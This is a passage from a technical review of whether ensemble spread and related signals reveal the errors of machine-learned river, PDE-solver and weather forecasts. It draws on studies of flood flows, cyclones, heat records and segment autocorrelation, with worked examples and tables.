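But Gallant and Wilson also ranked the predictions by predicted flow alone, highest first. This ranking did almost as well, although it uses no information about disagreement between networks and could come from a single network. The next table gives the fraction of the original error that remained, for all test days and for the 10% of days with the highest observed flows.

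| Share of predictions removed | All days: spread | All days: predicted flow | All days: oracle | Highest flows: spread | Highest flows: predicted flow | Highest flows: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.294 | 0.351 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.670 | 0.208 |
| 20% | 0.183 | 0.217 | 0.080 | 0.465 | 0.575 | 0.144 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.025 | 0.279 | 0.347 | 0.062 |

Over all days, removing the 10% of predictions with the widest spread cut the error by 71%. Removing the 10% with the highest predicted flow cut it by 65%, and a perfect ranking would have cut it by 86%. Most of the spread's apparent skill comes from the fact that big flows have big errors when measured in millimetres per day. Any quantity that rises with flow will rank predictions well when the set ranges from frozen creeks to mountain rivers in flood.

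Among the highest flows, where that contrast is weaker, the spread ranked errors less well. Removing the tenth of forecasts with the widest spread cut the error by 39%, whereas a perfect ranking would have cut it by 79%. The spread still ranked errors much better than chance, and it beat predicted flow by more here than over all days, particularly after the first few removals. Disagreement between the networks therefore carries some information about error beyond the size of the flow. Someone comparing several rivers that are all in flood would get some help from it, though much less than they would expect from an AUSE of 0.071.

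Pooling the catchments also makes the signal look better than it is. When Gallant and Wilson computed the AUSE within each catchment, it ranged from 0.024 to 0.470, with a median of about 0.14. Roughly nine in ten catchments scored worse than the pooled data. This is probably because the pooled score improves when the signal distinguishes volatile rivers from calm ones, which doesn't help a town on a single river.

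Catchments with better ranking did not have better sizing, either. The UDF was above 1 in all 269 catchments, ranging from 1.03 to 10.8. The tenth of catchments with the best ranking had a median UDF of 3.45, the highest of any tenth.

### What else goes into the error

Gallant and Wilson trained the networks to minimise squared error, which teaches a network to predict the average outcome for a given set of inputs. The spread of their predictions therefore omits the river's own randomness, so it doesn't show that the networks were four times worse than they should have been. In the Swiss training records that Baste, Lerch and colleagues (2026) describe in *The need for uncertainty*, about 100 mm of rain fell in a day on 27 occasions, but only six of them produced flows above 40 mm per day. A network that must give one number will usually predict a flow between the floods and the ordinary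 responses, and ten such networks can agree closely on it.

Ten perfect estimates of the average would have zero spread and an infinite UDF, so Gallant and Wilson put more weight on the UDF's growth than on its level. The river's randomness also increases with flow, and they acknowledge that model error alone cannot explain the growth. Whatever the cause, a user who has only the spread faces the same gap between it and the actual error.

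Gauges also add some error. Most measure the height of the water, which hydrologists convert to flow with a rating curve fitted to occasional direct measurements. A record flood lies beyond those measurements, so its "observed" flow is partly an extrapolation. Gallant and Wilson cite typical errors of 10 to 20% for high flows and more for extreme ones. These errors are serious but unlikely to explain a UDF of 18. Even if gauge error made up half the error variance for flows above the historical maximum, removing it would lower the UDF only to about 13.

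The networks also share their weather data, so any error in those data that pushes all ten forecasts the same way does not show up in the spread. The architecture may also cause shared errors. *Unveiling the Limits of Deep Learning Models in Hydrological Extrapolation Tasks* (Baste and colleagues, 2025) reports that an LSTM given artificial storms of increasing intensity in Swiss catchments could not predict flows above about 75 mm per day, although its training data included peaks of around 180. Networks with different seeds would probably have similar ceilings, and could agree on a flow far below the real one.

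### Evidence from other rivers and other networks

Gallant and Wilson studied one architecture on unregulated rivers in British Columbia and Alberta, but at least the under-dispersion they found also occurs elsewhere. In *Testing discharge assimilation strategies to enhance short-range AI-based operational rainfall–runoff forecasts*, Saint-Fleur, Gaume and colleagues (2026) worked with 531 river basins in the United States and 338 in France. They made ensembles by feeding an LSTM different weather forecasts instead of retraining it with different seeds. The resulting river forecasts were too close together, even when the researchers replaced the weather forecasts with a much more varied set based on the historical climate.

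It is an open question whether another architecture would have a better spread. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, trained models on 918 central European catchments with data from 1960 to 1990 and tested them on the warmer years from 2000 to 2023. The LSTM was the most accurate in both periods, but it lost more accuracy in the warmer one than a hybrid of a neural network and a conventional river model. The comparison concerns accuracy, and a model that loses less accuracy in a new climate could still have a spread that is too small.

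The obvious way to add the missing randomness is to train the network to predict a probability distribution instead of a single flow. *Quantification of Data and Model Uncertainty for Deep Learning-based Streamflow Prediction* (Peng, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three versions of an LSTM in 17 US watersheds. The first varied the weights of its final layer, which plays a role similar to varying the seed. The second kept its weights fixed and predicted a distribution, and the third did both. With varied weights alone, the share of observed flows inside the ensemble's range dropped markedly at high flows. With a predicted distribution alone, the share was around 0.7 in many watersheds. The version that combined the two methods did best.

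Peng and colleagues also found that uncertainty from the weights mattered most at low flows, while uncertainty from the predicted distribution grew as flows rose. This fits the Canadian result. An ensemble of networks that each predict a single number omits the uncertainty that grows fastest as flows approach flood level, so its spread increasingly underestimates the error.

Predicting a distribution reduces the underestimation of extreme flows but doesn't eliminate it. Baste and colleagues trained three LSTMs that predict distributions on 196 Swiss catchments and examined the highest 0.1% of flows in the test years. An ordinary LSTM was too low on about 94% of these flows, by 21 mm per day on average. With the best calibrated of the three new models, 67% of them fell below the 99th percentile of the predicted distribution.

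The remaining 33% is hard to interpret. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, one flow in a hundred would exceed the predicted 99th percentile, and many of those would be among the highest flows on record. The results for all days are a cleaner test. Observed flows fell in the band just above the model's 95th percentile about twice as often as they should have, so its upper tail was too thin.

Ruparell, Hascoet and colleagues (2026), in *Joint distribution of upstream runoff governs downstream river-discharge prediction uncertainty*, found a similar shortfall at 793 gauges in Japan. They trained two LSTMs with a score that compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed flow. At the median gauge, ranges meant to contain 90% of observations contained 68% for one model and 78% for the other.

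Ruparell and colleagues then predicted the runoff of many small catchments separately and added it up along the river network. When they drew the random part of each catchment's runoff independently, coverage at the median gauge fell to 29% and 36%. Independent errors partly cancel in a sum. Nine upstream catchments, each with a spread of 1, give a total with a spread of 3, but if all nine are high or low together, the total has a spread of 9. When they instead matched high draws with high draws across the catchments, coverage returned to 67% and 77%. Drawing independently had more than halved the spread, but the average prediction was equally accurate with either method.

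These three studies of predicted distributions measured coverage and overall scores. They did not test whether the width of the distribution ranks errors better than predicted flow does, so the evidence on that question still comes from the Canadian networks.

Wider distributions can produce more correct flood warnings, but they also produce more overestimates. Baste and colleagues sorted Swiss floods into severity classes and compared warnings based on the ordinary LSTM with warnings based on the 99th percentile of their best calibrated model. For 1,303 floods of the kind expected every two to ten years, the ordinary LSTM gave the right class 337 times and too high a class 25 times. The 99th percentile was right 704 times and too high 261 times. For 139 rarer floods, the number of correct warnings rose only from 21 to 35. *QDeepGR4J* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in an ensemble that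 predicts upper and lower bounds on the flow of Australian rivers. Its bounds included more of the peaks but greatly overestimated some of them.

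## Ensemble spread outside the training range

Gallant and Wilson's river networks had too little spread everywhere, and the shortfall was largest on days when a river ran higher than at any time in its training record. Yet researchers often recommend ensembles for such unfamiliar cases, expecting a wide spread to mark a forecast outside the training range. Experiments with learned equation solvers support this expectation in a simple setting. Developers of weather models have trained ensembles specifically to have a useful spread, and researchers have tested some of these on cyclones and record temperatures.

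### Ten solvers for the heat equation

A neural operator is a network that learns to solve a differential equation from solved examples. Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, tested whether such networks can signal their own errors on unfamiliar problems. Their simplest case was the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out along a rod:

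$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = k\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

Here $u$ is the temperature at position $x$ and time $t$, and $k$ is the diffusivity, which sets how quickly heat spreads. The starting temperatures and the conditions at the ends of the rod were the same for every solution, so only $k$ varied. The researchers trained the networks on 400 solutions with $k$ between 1 and 5, then had them predict solutions with $k$ between 7 and 8. The equation contains no randomness, so the errors came from the networks.

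One study compared an ensemble of ten networks, each starting from different random weights, with three methods that take less computation because they need only one network. A Bayesian method estimated how far the weights in the last layer could move without spoiling the fit. A second method trained the network to output a variance with each prediction. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, made repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off. For $k$ between 7 and 8, only the ensemble gave a range (three standard deviations either side of its mean) that contained the true solution. The other methods gave narrow ranges around wrong answers.

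To measure how well each uncertainty estimate followed the errors, Mouli and colleagues used the normalized Mean Rescaled Confidence Interval (n-MeRCI):

$$\text{n-MeRCI} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau\sigma_i - \bar{e}}{e_{\max} - \bar{e}}$$

At each of $N$ points, $e_i$ is the absolute error and $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty estimate, which for an ensemble is the spread. The average error is $\bar{e}$ and the largest is $e_{\max}$. The factor $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the ratios $e_i/\sigma_i$, so multiplying every estimate by $\tau$ makes the estimates cover 95% of the errors. The score is 0 if the estimates are proportional to the errors. A score near 1 or above means the estimates carry little information about where the errors are.

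In this invented example, the errors at five points are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. With so few points, $\tau$ is the largest ratio.

| Uncertainty estimates at the five points | $\tau$ | Average rescaled estimate | n-MeRCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 1.56 |

The estimates in the top row are all ten times too small, yet they get a perfect score because n-MeRCI, like the AUSE, does not measure whether estimates are the right size.

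The ensemble scored 0.05 on the heat equation, compared with about 0.8 for the other methods. It also did better on two harder equations, one for flow through a porous material and the Stefan problem, whose solution has a sharp moving front.

An ensemble can have a low n-MeRCI and still fail dangerously, because the 95th percentile doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of ratios are. Suppose 96 points out of 100 have an error of 1 and a spread of 1, while the other four have an error of 10 and a spread of 0.1. The n-MeRCI is about −0.05, which looks nearly perfect, although the spread is smallest where the errors are largest. The heat-equation result therefore shows that the spread followed the error over most of the solution, but there could still be a small region where all ten networks agreed closely on a wrong prediction.

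### Why the members disagreed, and when they might not

Mouli and colleagues found that, although all ten networks matched the solved examples, they processed the input quite differently. One relied mostly on its slowly varying components, while another used components at every available scale. The networks' internal values differed just before the last layer even for a familiar $k$, but that layer then mapped them all to nearly the same answer. For an unfamiliar $k$ it did not remove the differences, so the predictions differed too. On this account, the single-network methods did worse because they make only small changes to one trained network, and the resulting networks give similar predictions everywhere.

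This explains why members can disagree outside the training range, but not why their disagreement should be the right size. Suppose that member $i$ predicts

$$x_i(k) = y(k) + a_i\,g(k)$$

where $y(k)$ is the truth, $g(k)$ is zero throughout the training range and grows outside it, and $a_i$ depends on the member's random starting weights. The spread is then the standard deviation of the $a_i$ multiplied by $|g(k)|$, and the error of the ensemble mean is $|\bar{a}|\,|g(k)|$.

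If three members have $a_i$ of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the ensemble mean is correct. If they have 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the spread is the same but the error is ten times the spread. In the second ensemble, spread and error still grow together as $k$ moves away from the training range, so the spread ranks the errors perfectly and the n-MeRCI is 0. If all three members have an $a_i$ of 1, they make the same error and there is no spread. The training data cannot distinguish these cases, because $g(k)$ is zero throughout the training data.

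In the Stefan problem, networks with different seeds produced a large false oscillation in different places. Errors that differ between members show up in the spread. The river networks seem closer to the ensemble with 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, because their spread ranked errors moderately well at high flows but was far too small.

### Forcing one network to disagree with itself

Ten networks take ten times as much computing to train and run, which removes much of the reason for replacing a conventional equation solver. Mouli and colleagues therefore built DiverseNO, a single network with several output heads. The heads share every layer except the last, and each makes its own prediction. During training, the researchers subtract a diversity term from the average error of the $M$ heads:

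$$\text{loss} = \text{average error} - \frac{2\lambda}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m<j}\lVert\theta_m-\theta_j\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_m$ stands for the last-layer weights of head $m$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the heads apart. Each head must still match the solved examples, so the heads have room to differ mainly on other inputs.

Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because results on familiar data are always best with no diversity. The researchers picked the largest $\lambda$ that kept the error on familiar data within 10% of their best, a threshold they call arbitrary. With this rule, DiverseNO's n-MeRCI was 2 to 70 times better than those of the other single-network methods and similar to the full ensemble's. But the amount of disagreement then depends partly on a $\lambda$ chosen without testing on unfamiliar data, which is another reason to trust the spread for ranking predictions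 by likely error but not for estimating how large the errors are.

The spread can also guide corrections to a prediction. In each of these equations, a physical total, such as the heat in the rod, follows a known law, so a program can correct a prediction that breaks it. The correction changes the prediction most where the spread is widest, so it helps only if the errors are largest there. On a mildly unfamiliar Stefan problem, DiverseNO's spread was wide at some false dips in the solution, and the correction removed them. With the Bayesian method's estimates, the correction altered an accurate part of the solution and left a false dip elsewhere. For the network that output its own variance, the correction made the error on the porous-material equation many times larger. On very unfamiliar problems, errors on the two harder equations stayed high with every method.

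### Training an ensemble to have the right spread

The disagreement produced by the random seeds and the diversity term is not checked against real outcomes. Weather forecasters have decades of outcomes to train on, so they can train a model to produce the spread itself. The main alternative is to perturb the starting state of a model trained to give a single answer. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) did this with three such models in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, examining global results and, in more detail, the 2022 floods in Pakistan and heatwave in China. Simple random noise gave about as realistic a spread as bred vectors, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of perturbation. None of the perturbed ensembles matched ensembles designed to be probabilistic.

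Several of the newer weather models learn their spread by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For members $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an observed value $y$, it is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the members' average distance from the truth, and the second lowers the score as the members move apart. If the temperature turns out to be 20 °C, two members at 22 °C score 2. Members at 18 and 22 °C are just as far from the truth on average, but they score 1. An ensemble can't improve its score indefinitely by spreading out, because the first term eventually grows faster than the second.

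The weight on the second term controls how much spread is best. Suppose the truth follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the members follow a bell curve with the same centre and standard deviation $s$. If a developer multiplies the spread term by a weight $w$, the expected score of a very large ensemble is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(\sqrt{1+s^2}-\frac{w\,s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

and it is lowest when $s = w/\sqrt{2-w^2}$. The correct spread is 1.

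| Weight on the spread term | Spread with the lowest expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 15/16 | 0.89 |
| 3/4 | 0.63 |
| 1/2 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 |

The weight can fall below 1 by accident. The double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero, and this shrinks the average spread term by a factor of $(n-1)/n$. Training with 16 members therefore has the same effect as a weight of 15/16, and training with two has the same effect as a weight of 1/2. The "fair" CRPS corrects this by dividing by $2n(n-1)$ instead of $2n^2$. But *FourCastNet 3* describes how the fair score can make training unstable, because if one of two members hits the truth, the score is zero however far away the other member is. *FourCastNet 3* started training with the ordinary score and 16 members, and switched to the fair score later.

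Ephrati and Woodfield (2025), in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, varied the weight on the spread term in Lorenz '96, a test system with slow and fast variables. Their forecast models tracked the slow variables and replaced the fast ones with learned random noise. Lowering the weight narrowed the ensemble at short lead times, as the formula predicts, but it also increased the errors. They suggest that the spread term reduces overfitting by keeping the members from collapsing onto one path. In one of their two test cases, ensembles from the models trained with a low weight spread out more than the others later in the forecast, because those models amplified small differences faster.

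Even with the full weight, the spread did not always match the error. Models that added noise of a fixed strength had too much spread at every lead time, while models whose noise depended on the state of the system had too little for the first 1 to 1.5 time units, equivalent to roughly five to seven days in the atmosphere. The spread therefore depends on the form of the model as well as the score. The models were small, with at most 160 parameters, and the test cases came from the same conditions as the training data.

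Training on the CRPS can fit the spread to the cases in the training record, but on an unfamiliar case the model has to extrapolate both its mean and its spread. Whether it extrapolates the spread well has to be tested.

### Cyclones: better tracks, too little spread in the winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned ensembles, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. FGN, by Alet and colleagues, combines four retrained networks with random noise. The study scored each ensemble by the probability it placed around each storm's observed position.

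The learned models predicted storm position better than the physics-based ensemble for most storms. In 2025, FGN did better on about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, and GenCast on 78%. The shares were lower for 2021 to 2023, at 68% of 106 storms for GenCast and 58% for FourCastNet 3. However, Chalumeau and colleagues note that in another benchmark, TCBench, a US physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the learned ensembles it was compared with.

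FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times in 2025. Chalumeau and colleagues also made rank histograms of the strongest wind over the whole forecast at each place near a storm. The histograms were U-shaped for all three learned models, which means the actual wind fell outside the ensemble too often. If the members all tended to forecast weak winds, the actual wind would be above every member too often. But it was also below every member too often, which suggests that the ensembles had too little spread as well. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread in 2025.

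FourCastNet 3's spread-skill ratio was close to 1 over the whole world in 2020, but its spread was too small around cyclones in the following three years. Cyclones cover so little of the globe that they barely affect a global average, so a global check reveals little about the spread around them. The size of the wind errors is somewhat uncertain because the reference datasets are model-based reconstructions, and one of them, ERA5, is known to underestimate cyclone winds. The sample also includes only storms that became strong, which by itself makes forecasts look too weak.

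The position scores and histograms show that the learned ensembles predicted storm positions better and that their wind forecasts had too little spread. Because both pool many storms, they don't show whether the storms with the widest ensembles had the largest errors.

### Records that no member reached

In earlier work on extreme weather, Sun and colleagues (2025) questioned whether learned models could forecast severe cyclones unlike those in their training data. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that GraphCast and two other learned models underpredicted both the number and the intensity of record-breaking extremes, and that the errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. They took this as a sign that such models are structurally limited in their ability to extrapolate.

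*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) disputes that conclusion. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast and, like the river networks, learned to predict the average of the possible outcomes. That average is milder than the most extreme outcome even when the model has learned everything correctly. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, whether the learned models or the physics-based forecast did better on record temperatures depended on which dataset they treated as the truth. For record winds, the physics-based forecast had smaller errors whichever dataset they used, so the learned models' weakness there appears more robust. A single forecast has no spread, so these results can't show whether an ensemble would have given a warning.

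*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles on the heat records of 2022. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The table gives the share of these records that exceeded every ensemble member, over lead times from 12 hours to five days. It also gives the ratio of the number of records that occurred to the number the ensemble implied. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a higher one means the ensemble forecast too few records. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen are the operational versions of FGN and GenCast, respectively.

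| Ensemble | Members | Records above every member | Records observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 50 | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| The same, statistically corrected | 51 | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 64 | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 56 | 11–21% | about 0.95 |

The truth would be above every member of a perfect 50-member ensemble on about 2% of all days. The figure would be higher on record days, because they are chosen for their extreme temperatures, so there is no simple target for the third column. The column is also not enough by itself to judge an ensemble. After Wessel and colleagues used past errors to correct the mean and spread of the physics-based ensemble, it missed as few records as the learned ensembles but forecast far too many. The learned ensembles forecast about the right number.

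The result is weaker when the forecasts are checked against thermometers. At 5,778 weather stations, 50 to 52% of heat records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Part of the difference from the main test is that a station measures a single spot, while a forecast describes a grid cell many kilometres wide. The learned models had also trained on the kind of gridded analysis used in the main test.

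Even among gridded datasets, the one used as truth affects which cases count as records. ERA5 contains about 623,000 record cases for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. An ensemble can therefore miss a record in one dataset that is absent from the other.

A temperature that breaks a local record can still be familiar to these models. They use the same weights for the whole globe, so a temperature never seen in London may be common in the training data for Spain. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point, and add that a state of the atmosphere can be unfamiliar without breaking any record. The heat-equation test was stricter because no training example had a diffusivity above 5. Weather researchers can get closer to that test by removing extreme events from the training data and retraining the model, an approach that Wessel and colleagues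 credit to Sun and colleagues.

### Good forecasts of extremes and warnings of bad ones

The weather studies mostly test whether an ensemble forecasts extremes well. A user who wants a warning signal needs to know whether the spread is wide when the forecast is bad, and a good score on extremes doesn't show that.

Van Velthoven and colleagues show how a good score can arise for other reasons. They used a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. For heat two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 21% better than the physics-based ensemble, but about 99% of the gain came from cases where no record fell. The model had put less probability on records that did not happen, which means fewer false alarms. When a record did fall, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

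By contrast, when temperatures fell far below the old record, WeatherNext 2's average score was about half that of the physics-based ensemble, and lower is better. In forecasts ten days ahead, however, WeatherNext 2 predicted the most extreme winds about five times as often as they occurred. These figures rest on few events, since extreme cold and wind each had only about 200 cases, many of them probably from the same cold spells or storms.

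Wessel and colleagues come closer to testing the spread as a warning. They grouped temperature forecasts by spread and compared the spread with the typical error in each group. For WeatherNext 2 the two matched in every group, including the most uncertain forecasts. WeatherGen slightly underestimated the error where its spread was large. This is good evidence that, over land in general, the learned spread shows which forecasts are likely to have larger errors and roughly how large those errors will be. But the groups pool all the forecasts for 2022, most of them for ordinary weather, so a failure confined to extreme days could go unnoticed, as it did in the global check of FourCastNet 3.

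The physics-based ensemble failed in this way during the July 2022 heatwave. Four and a half days before London's record temperature on 19 July, it and the learned ensembles gave similar forecasts. As the day approached, the members of the physics-based ensemble converged on temperatures that were too low, and in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member was too cool. Anyone using the spread as a warning would have become more confident in a wrong forecast.

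## Autocorrelation within short predicted segments

An ensemble's spread depends only on where its members are at the forecast moment, so it can be the same whether they kept their order since the previous step or scattered at random. A segment forecaster can distinguish these cases because each of its samples covers several adjacent time steps. Wyrod and colleagues use these samples to compute segment autocorrelation, which measures how closely the members' states at one step are related to their states at the next.

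Low autocorrelation seems to be a reason to doubt a prediction, because it suggests that the current state gives little information about the next one. But autocorrelation can also rise when errors grow faster, even in a simple linear system, so a high value is not a reason for confidence.

### Forecasting by matching segments

Most learned forecasters model the next state given the recent ones. A segment forecaster models the joint distribution of $n$ adjacent states, which is the probability of the whole sequence. The definition of conditional probability links the two:

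$$p(x_t \mid x_{t-1},\dots,x_{t-n+1}) = \frac{p(x_t,\,x_{t-1},\dots,x_{t-n+1})}{p(x_{t-1},\dots,x_{t-n+1})}$$

The model can draw samples from the joint distribution but does not compute its value, so a user cannot simply do the division. Wyrod and colleagues approximate it by selecting samples that fit the present:

1. Draw a large pool of $N$ segments from the model, without giving it any information about the present.
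2. Measure the distance between each segment's earlier steps and the observed history.
3. Keep the $k$ segments with the smallest distances. These form the local ensemble.
4. Use the last step of the best match as the forecast.

For a longer forecast, the program adds the new state to the history and repeats the matching. It can reuse the same pool each time.

Suppose a river stood at 4.0 m yesterday and 5.0 m today, and the model has produced five three-day segments.

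| Segment | Yesterday (m) | Today (m) | Tomorrow (m) | Distance from the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| B | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 0.22 |
| C | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 0.28 |
| D | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.00 |

With $k = 3$, the local ensemble is A, B and C, and the forecast is 6.1 m. Segment D matches today's level exactly, but its river is falling. If the segments had covered only today and tomorrow, D would have matched as well as A.

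Wyrod and colleagues used two-step segments in their tests, so they matched on a single state. That is reasonable for their two test systems, Lorenz-63 and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves along a line. Neither system has any randomness, and the model works with the complete state, so a single state determines what happens next. A river level is only a small part of a catchment's state, so a single reading does not determine what happens next.

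The pool of 50,000 segments is plenty for Lorenz-63 but sparse for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The attractor, the set of states that a chaotic system keeps returning to, has a dimension of about 2.06 for Lorenz-63 and 8.67 for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. If $N$ samples fill a $D$-dimensional attractor evenly, the distance to the nearest one is typically about $N^{-1/D}$ times the attractor's size, which is about 0.5% for Lorenz-63 and 29% for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. Halving that distance would take about four times as many samples for Lorenz-63 and 400 times as many for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. Wyrod and colleagues warn that matching may stop being meaningful when the samples are too sparse.

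They also describe an alternative that needs only one segment. The model turns a list of random numbers into a segment, and an optimiser adjusts those numbers until the segment's earlier steps match the history. They used this method to test the model's short-term accuracy. On Lorenz-63, the model's errors grew more slowly over the first Lyapunov time than those of a conventional next-step model. But a single segment is not an ensemble and has no autocorrelation, so the accuracy result and the warning signals come from different procedures.

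### Correlation across the local ensemble

Let $x_{t-1}^{(i)}$ and $x_t^{(i)}$ be the last two states of member $i$ in the local ensemble. The segment autocorrelation is

$$\text{AC} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(x_t^{(i)}-\bar{x}_t\big)\big(x_{t-1}^{(i)}-\bar{x}_{t-1}\big)}{\sigma_t\,\sigma_{t-1}}$$

where the means $\bar{x}$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ are taken across the $k$ members. This is the ordinary correlation between two columns of numbers, and it lies between −1 and 1. For segments A, B and C, the correlation between today's and tomorrow's levels is 0.65. A state with several variables has a separate value for each, so Lorenz-63 has three and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky model, which tracks 199 points along the line, has 199.

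Wyrod and colleagues chose correlation because it takes little computation and is easy to interpret. They note that other measures of dependence, such as mutual information, would also work. Correlation measures only linear relationships, so it can be low even when the earlier state fully determines the later one.

### Autocorrelation over time

Segment autocorrelation compares the same two moments across many possible versions of a predicted segment. "Autocorrelation" usually means comparing a single series with a delayed copy of itself, such as each day's river level with the previous day's over many years, which describes the system's average behaviour over time.

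Researchers use ordinary autocorrelation to check long simulations. Yang and Xue (2026), in *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting*, compute a flow's autocorrelation at increasing delays $\ell$ and fit the curve $e^{-\rho\ell}$ to it. The mixing rate $\rho$ is how fast the flow stops resembling its earlier states. In their test on turbulent flow through a channel, one of their generative models had a relative error of about 5% over the first 40 frames and a conventional neural operator had about 6%, but their mixing rates were off by 14% and 51%, respectively. This check revealed a fault that the short-term errors barely showed, but it needs the true trajectory, so it is not a label-free signal.

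Loh and Mireles James (2026), in *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, also consider autocorrelation on held-out data when choosing between learned models. They note that tracking a system accurately for a short time does not show that a model has the right recurring patterns.

Autocorrelation is also used to warn of tipping points, where a small change in conditions makes a system shift abruptly to a different state. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each state resembles the previous one more closely. If disturbances die away at a rate $\alpha$, the autocorrelation at delay $\Delta$ is $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$, which approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches zero. A rising value is therefore a warning about the system's stability, whether or not anyone has made a forecast.

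This warning can come too late when a measurement mixes the variable that is losing stability with others that are not. According to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, the autocorrelation of the mixture is an average weighted by variance. Suppose the critical variable's autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while a stable variable stays at 0.5 but receives random disturbances ten times as large. The autocorrelation of their sum rises only from 0.50 to 0.52, and it approaches 1 only when the system is very close to tipping. False alarms can also occur, because changes in the noise acting on a purely linear system with no tipping point can raise both its variance and its autocorrelation (*Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, 2026).

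### What the signal measures in a linear system

A linear example shows what segment autocorrelation responds to. Suppose that near the current state, the system follows

$$x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is random noise with standard deviation $q$. The number $a$ is the local growth factor. If $a$ is 2, two nearby states move twice as far apart in one step, and if it is 0.9 they move 10% closer. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the local ensemble at the earlier step, which measures how tightly the segments were matched.

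The covariance between the two steps is $a s^2$, because the noise is independent of the earlier state. The variance at the later step is $a^2s^2 + q^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\text{AC} = \frac{a s^2}{s\sqrt{a^2s^2+q^2}} = \frac{a s}{\sqrt{a^2s^2+q^2}}$$

The square of this is the share of the later variance that comes from differences between the members at the earlier step, and the rest comes from noise. The table shows the result for $q = 0.3$.

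| Growth factor $a$ | Width of the local ensemble $s$ | Spread at the next step | Segment autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Small errors shrink in the first row and double at every step in the second, yet the second row has the higher autocorrelation. Faster growth enlarges the differences between members while the noise stays the same, so the earlier state accounts for a larger share of the later variance. A user who treated high autocorrelation as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the wrong forecast.

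The first and third rows describe the same system and differ only in that the third uses tighter matching. Tighter matching normally improves the forecast, but here the autocorrelation falls from 0.95 to 0.29. The autocorrelation therefore depends on the pool size and $k$ as well as on the system. Even with these two settings fixed, it can change during a rollout as the forecast moves between densely and sparsely sampled parts of the attractor.

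At the other extreme, a forecaster could keep every segment without matching. If $a$ is the same everywhere and between 0 and 1, the ensemble then has the system's long-run variance, $s^2 = q^2/(1-a^2)$. The formula reduces to $\text{AC} = a$, which is the ordinary autocorrelation of the series at a delay of one step.

The local ensemble contains information about error growth, but dividing by the standard deviations removes it. Multiplying the autocorrelation by $\sigma_t/\sigma_{t-1}$ recovers $a$ exactly. The autocorrelation and the spread together also determine the noise, since $\sigma_t^2(1-\text{AC}^2) = q^2$. This may partly explain why Wyrod and colleagues found that their signals predicted error better together than separately.

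Very short steps also make growth hard to detect. The Lorenz-63 steps were 0.025 time units long. The Lyapunov exponent is about 0.905, so a small error grows by only about 2.3% per step on average. If $s$ equals $q$, raising $a$ from 1 to 1.023 increases the autocorrelation from 0.707 to 0.715.

### Low values with different causes

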